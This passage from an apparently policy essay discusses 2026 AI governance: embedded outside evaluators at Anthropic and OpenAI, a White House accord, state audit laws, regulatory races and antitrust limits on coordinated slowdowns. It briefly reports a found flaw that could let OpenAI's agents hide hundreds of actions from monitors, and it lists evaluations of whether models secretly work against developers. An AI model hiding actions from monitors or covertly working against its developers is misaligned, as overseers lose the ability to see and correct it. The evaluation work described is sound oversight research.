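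All these pressures arrived within about three months, so their effects can't be told apart by timing. A pause would be better evidence if the company made it before any incident became public, with no lawsuit pending, and on a product that customers wanted. None of the 2026 cases meets these conditions. There is also no record of the times when a company saw similar warning signs and carried on.

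OpenAI's motive for stopping matters for an international agreement. If it stopped because of liability, stronger liability law should produce more restraint, but only from companies that American courts can reach. Florida's attorney general poses little threat to a Chinese developer, for example. Restraint motivated by fear of a disaster would depend less on where a company is based and more on what its leaders believe.

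### Evaluators inside the companies

In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies had already called on governments to control the speed of frontier development, a stronger measure than pauses by individual firms. This would address companies' fear of stopping alone, since a government can slow every company within its borders at once. However, the letter is not binding, and a single government cannot slow its foreign rivals.

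In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the American think tank the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a narrower version, though they are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm. Governments would define in advance when the automation of AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. One of the paper's tests for any policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious developers.

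Amodei's September essay covered industry coordination, global cooperation and a step Anthropic could take alone, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that step. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested embedded evaluators as a way to reveal a firm's unreleased progress to its rivals.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for its work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

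Anthropic's terms for METR look better. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, excluding user data, legal matters and model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can ask for redactions in categories defined beforehand. METR may be less constrained by money than other evaluators, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

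OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but that their access falls well short of Altman's pledge.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
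| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of the tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and evaluators have no access to its internal chat. Their role also doesn't include telling rivals how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are, information that rivals would need under a pacing agreement. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, and some evaluators may get broader access in 2027.

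In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said outside assessment remained a core part of its safety work. Whoever is right, employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

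Outside access has already been useful. In a three-week trial, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

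### A voluntary accord and a legal duty

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

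The accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could, for example, hire an auditor who would find 20% of its lapses instead of one who would find 80%. The accord also sets no penalty, so only customers, investors or courts can make a company suffer for its lapses, and they can respond only to findings they hear about.

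By early December the companies had promised to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They would only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. OpenAI says its November agreements with the four assessors carry out its commitments under the accord.

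Some US states have passed binding laws instead of relying on voluntary promises. Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo outside audits, whether or not they have signed an accord. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the kind of promise made in Seoul enforceable in court, although companies still write much of the promise themselves.

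Fines of that size may not deter a large developer. If skipping a test would earn a company $100 million and the only loss were a $1 million fine, the chance of detection would have to be about 99% to deter it. Bad publicity and later lawsuits would add to the loss, and an audit could provide evidence for both. But the audit would still depend on weak tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that evaluation becomes less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

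### Governments that compete to regulate less

A government that fears falling behind a rival may weaken its safety rules, just as a company may shorten its safety tests. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. When governments act on this belief, their companies move faster, but each government faces more danger from the other countries' companies.

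Abiri argues that weakening safeguards to gain a lead in AI rests on three mistaken assumptions: that the lead will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that racing makes a country safer. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears that quickly, it is hard to justify permanently weakening safeguards for it. This argument will not persuade someone who believes a brief lead could be decisive. The evidence on how much regulation slows companies is also weaker for AI, because much of the research concerns environmental rules.

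The US government has moved further toward deregulation since 2025. In May of that year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. In December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Payne, 2025, *White House Executive Order*). The order also called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework to strengthen American dominance in AI. Even when the industry accord was signed after the summer's incidents, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

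This makes the two-level problem harder to solve. The federal government would have to enforce any treaty on American companies, and for now it is trying to stop some states from imposing their own rules. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask which American regulator would punish an American company for a breach.

### When companies agree to slow down

If governments do not set the pace of AI development, companies might try to agree on one among themselves. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the leading developers to delay better products looks a lot like one. Good intentions may not protect them, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

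There is good reason for competition law to cover safety agreements, since companies can also agree to be less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust. All three had the technology to clean it better than emissions law required, but they agreed not to compete by doing so.

Companies have more freedom under antitrust law when they act separately or set safety standards together. Anthropic and OpenAI could each admit evaluators without agreeing to limit what they sell, and the accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards. Amodei's proposal that the industry coordinate on speed is legally riskier. Congress could exempt such coordination from antitrust law, or a government could set the pace itself, which would also bind companies that refused to join.

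Smaller rivals have another reason to object, because a slowdown could protect the leading companies by holding every developer to the same speed. Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. A $10 million audit costs 0.1% of annual income for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

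A law can exempt small developers, and the danger may be real even if the company describing it would profit from a slowdown. One way to judge a company's proposal is to look at how each part would affect the company itself. Embedded evaluators cost Anthropic money and expose its mistakes, so that part of Amodei's proposal is hard to explain as protectionism. But the tighter chip controls he wants would mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.
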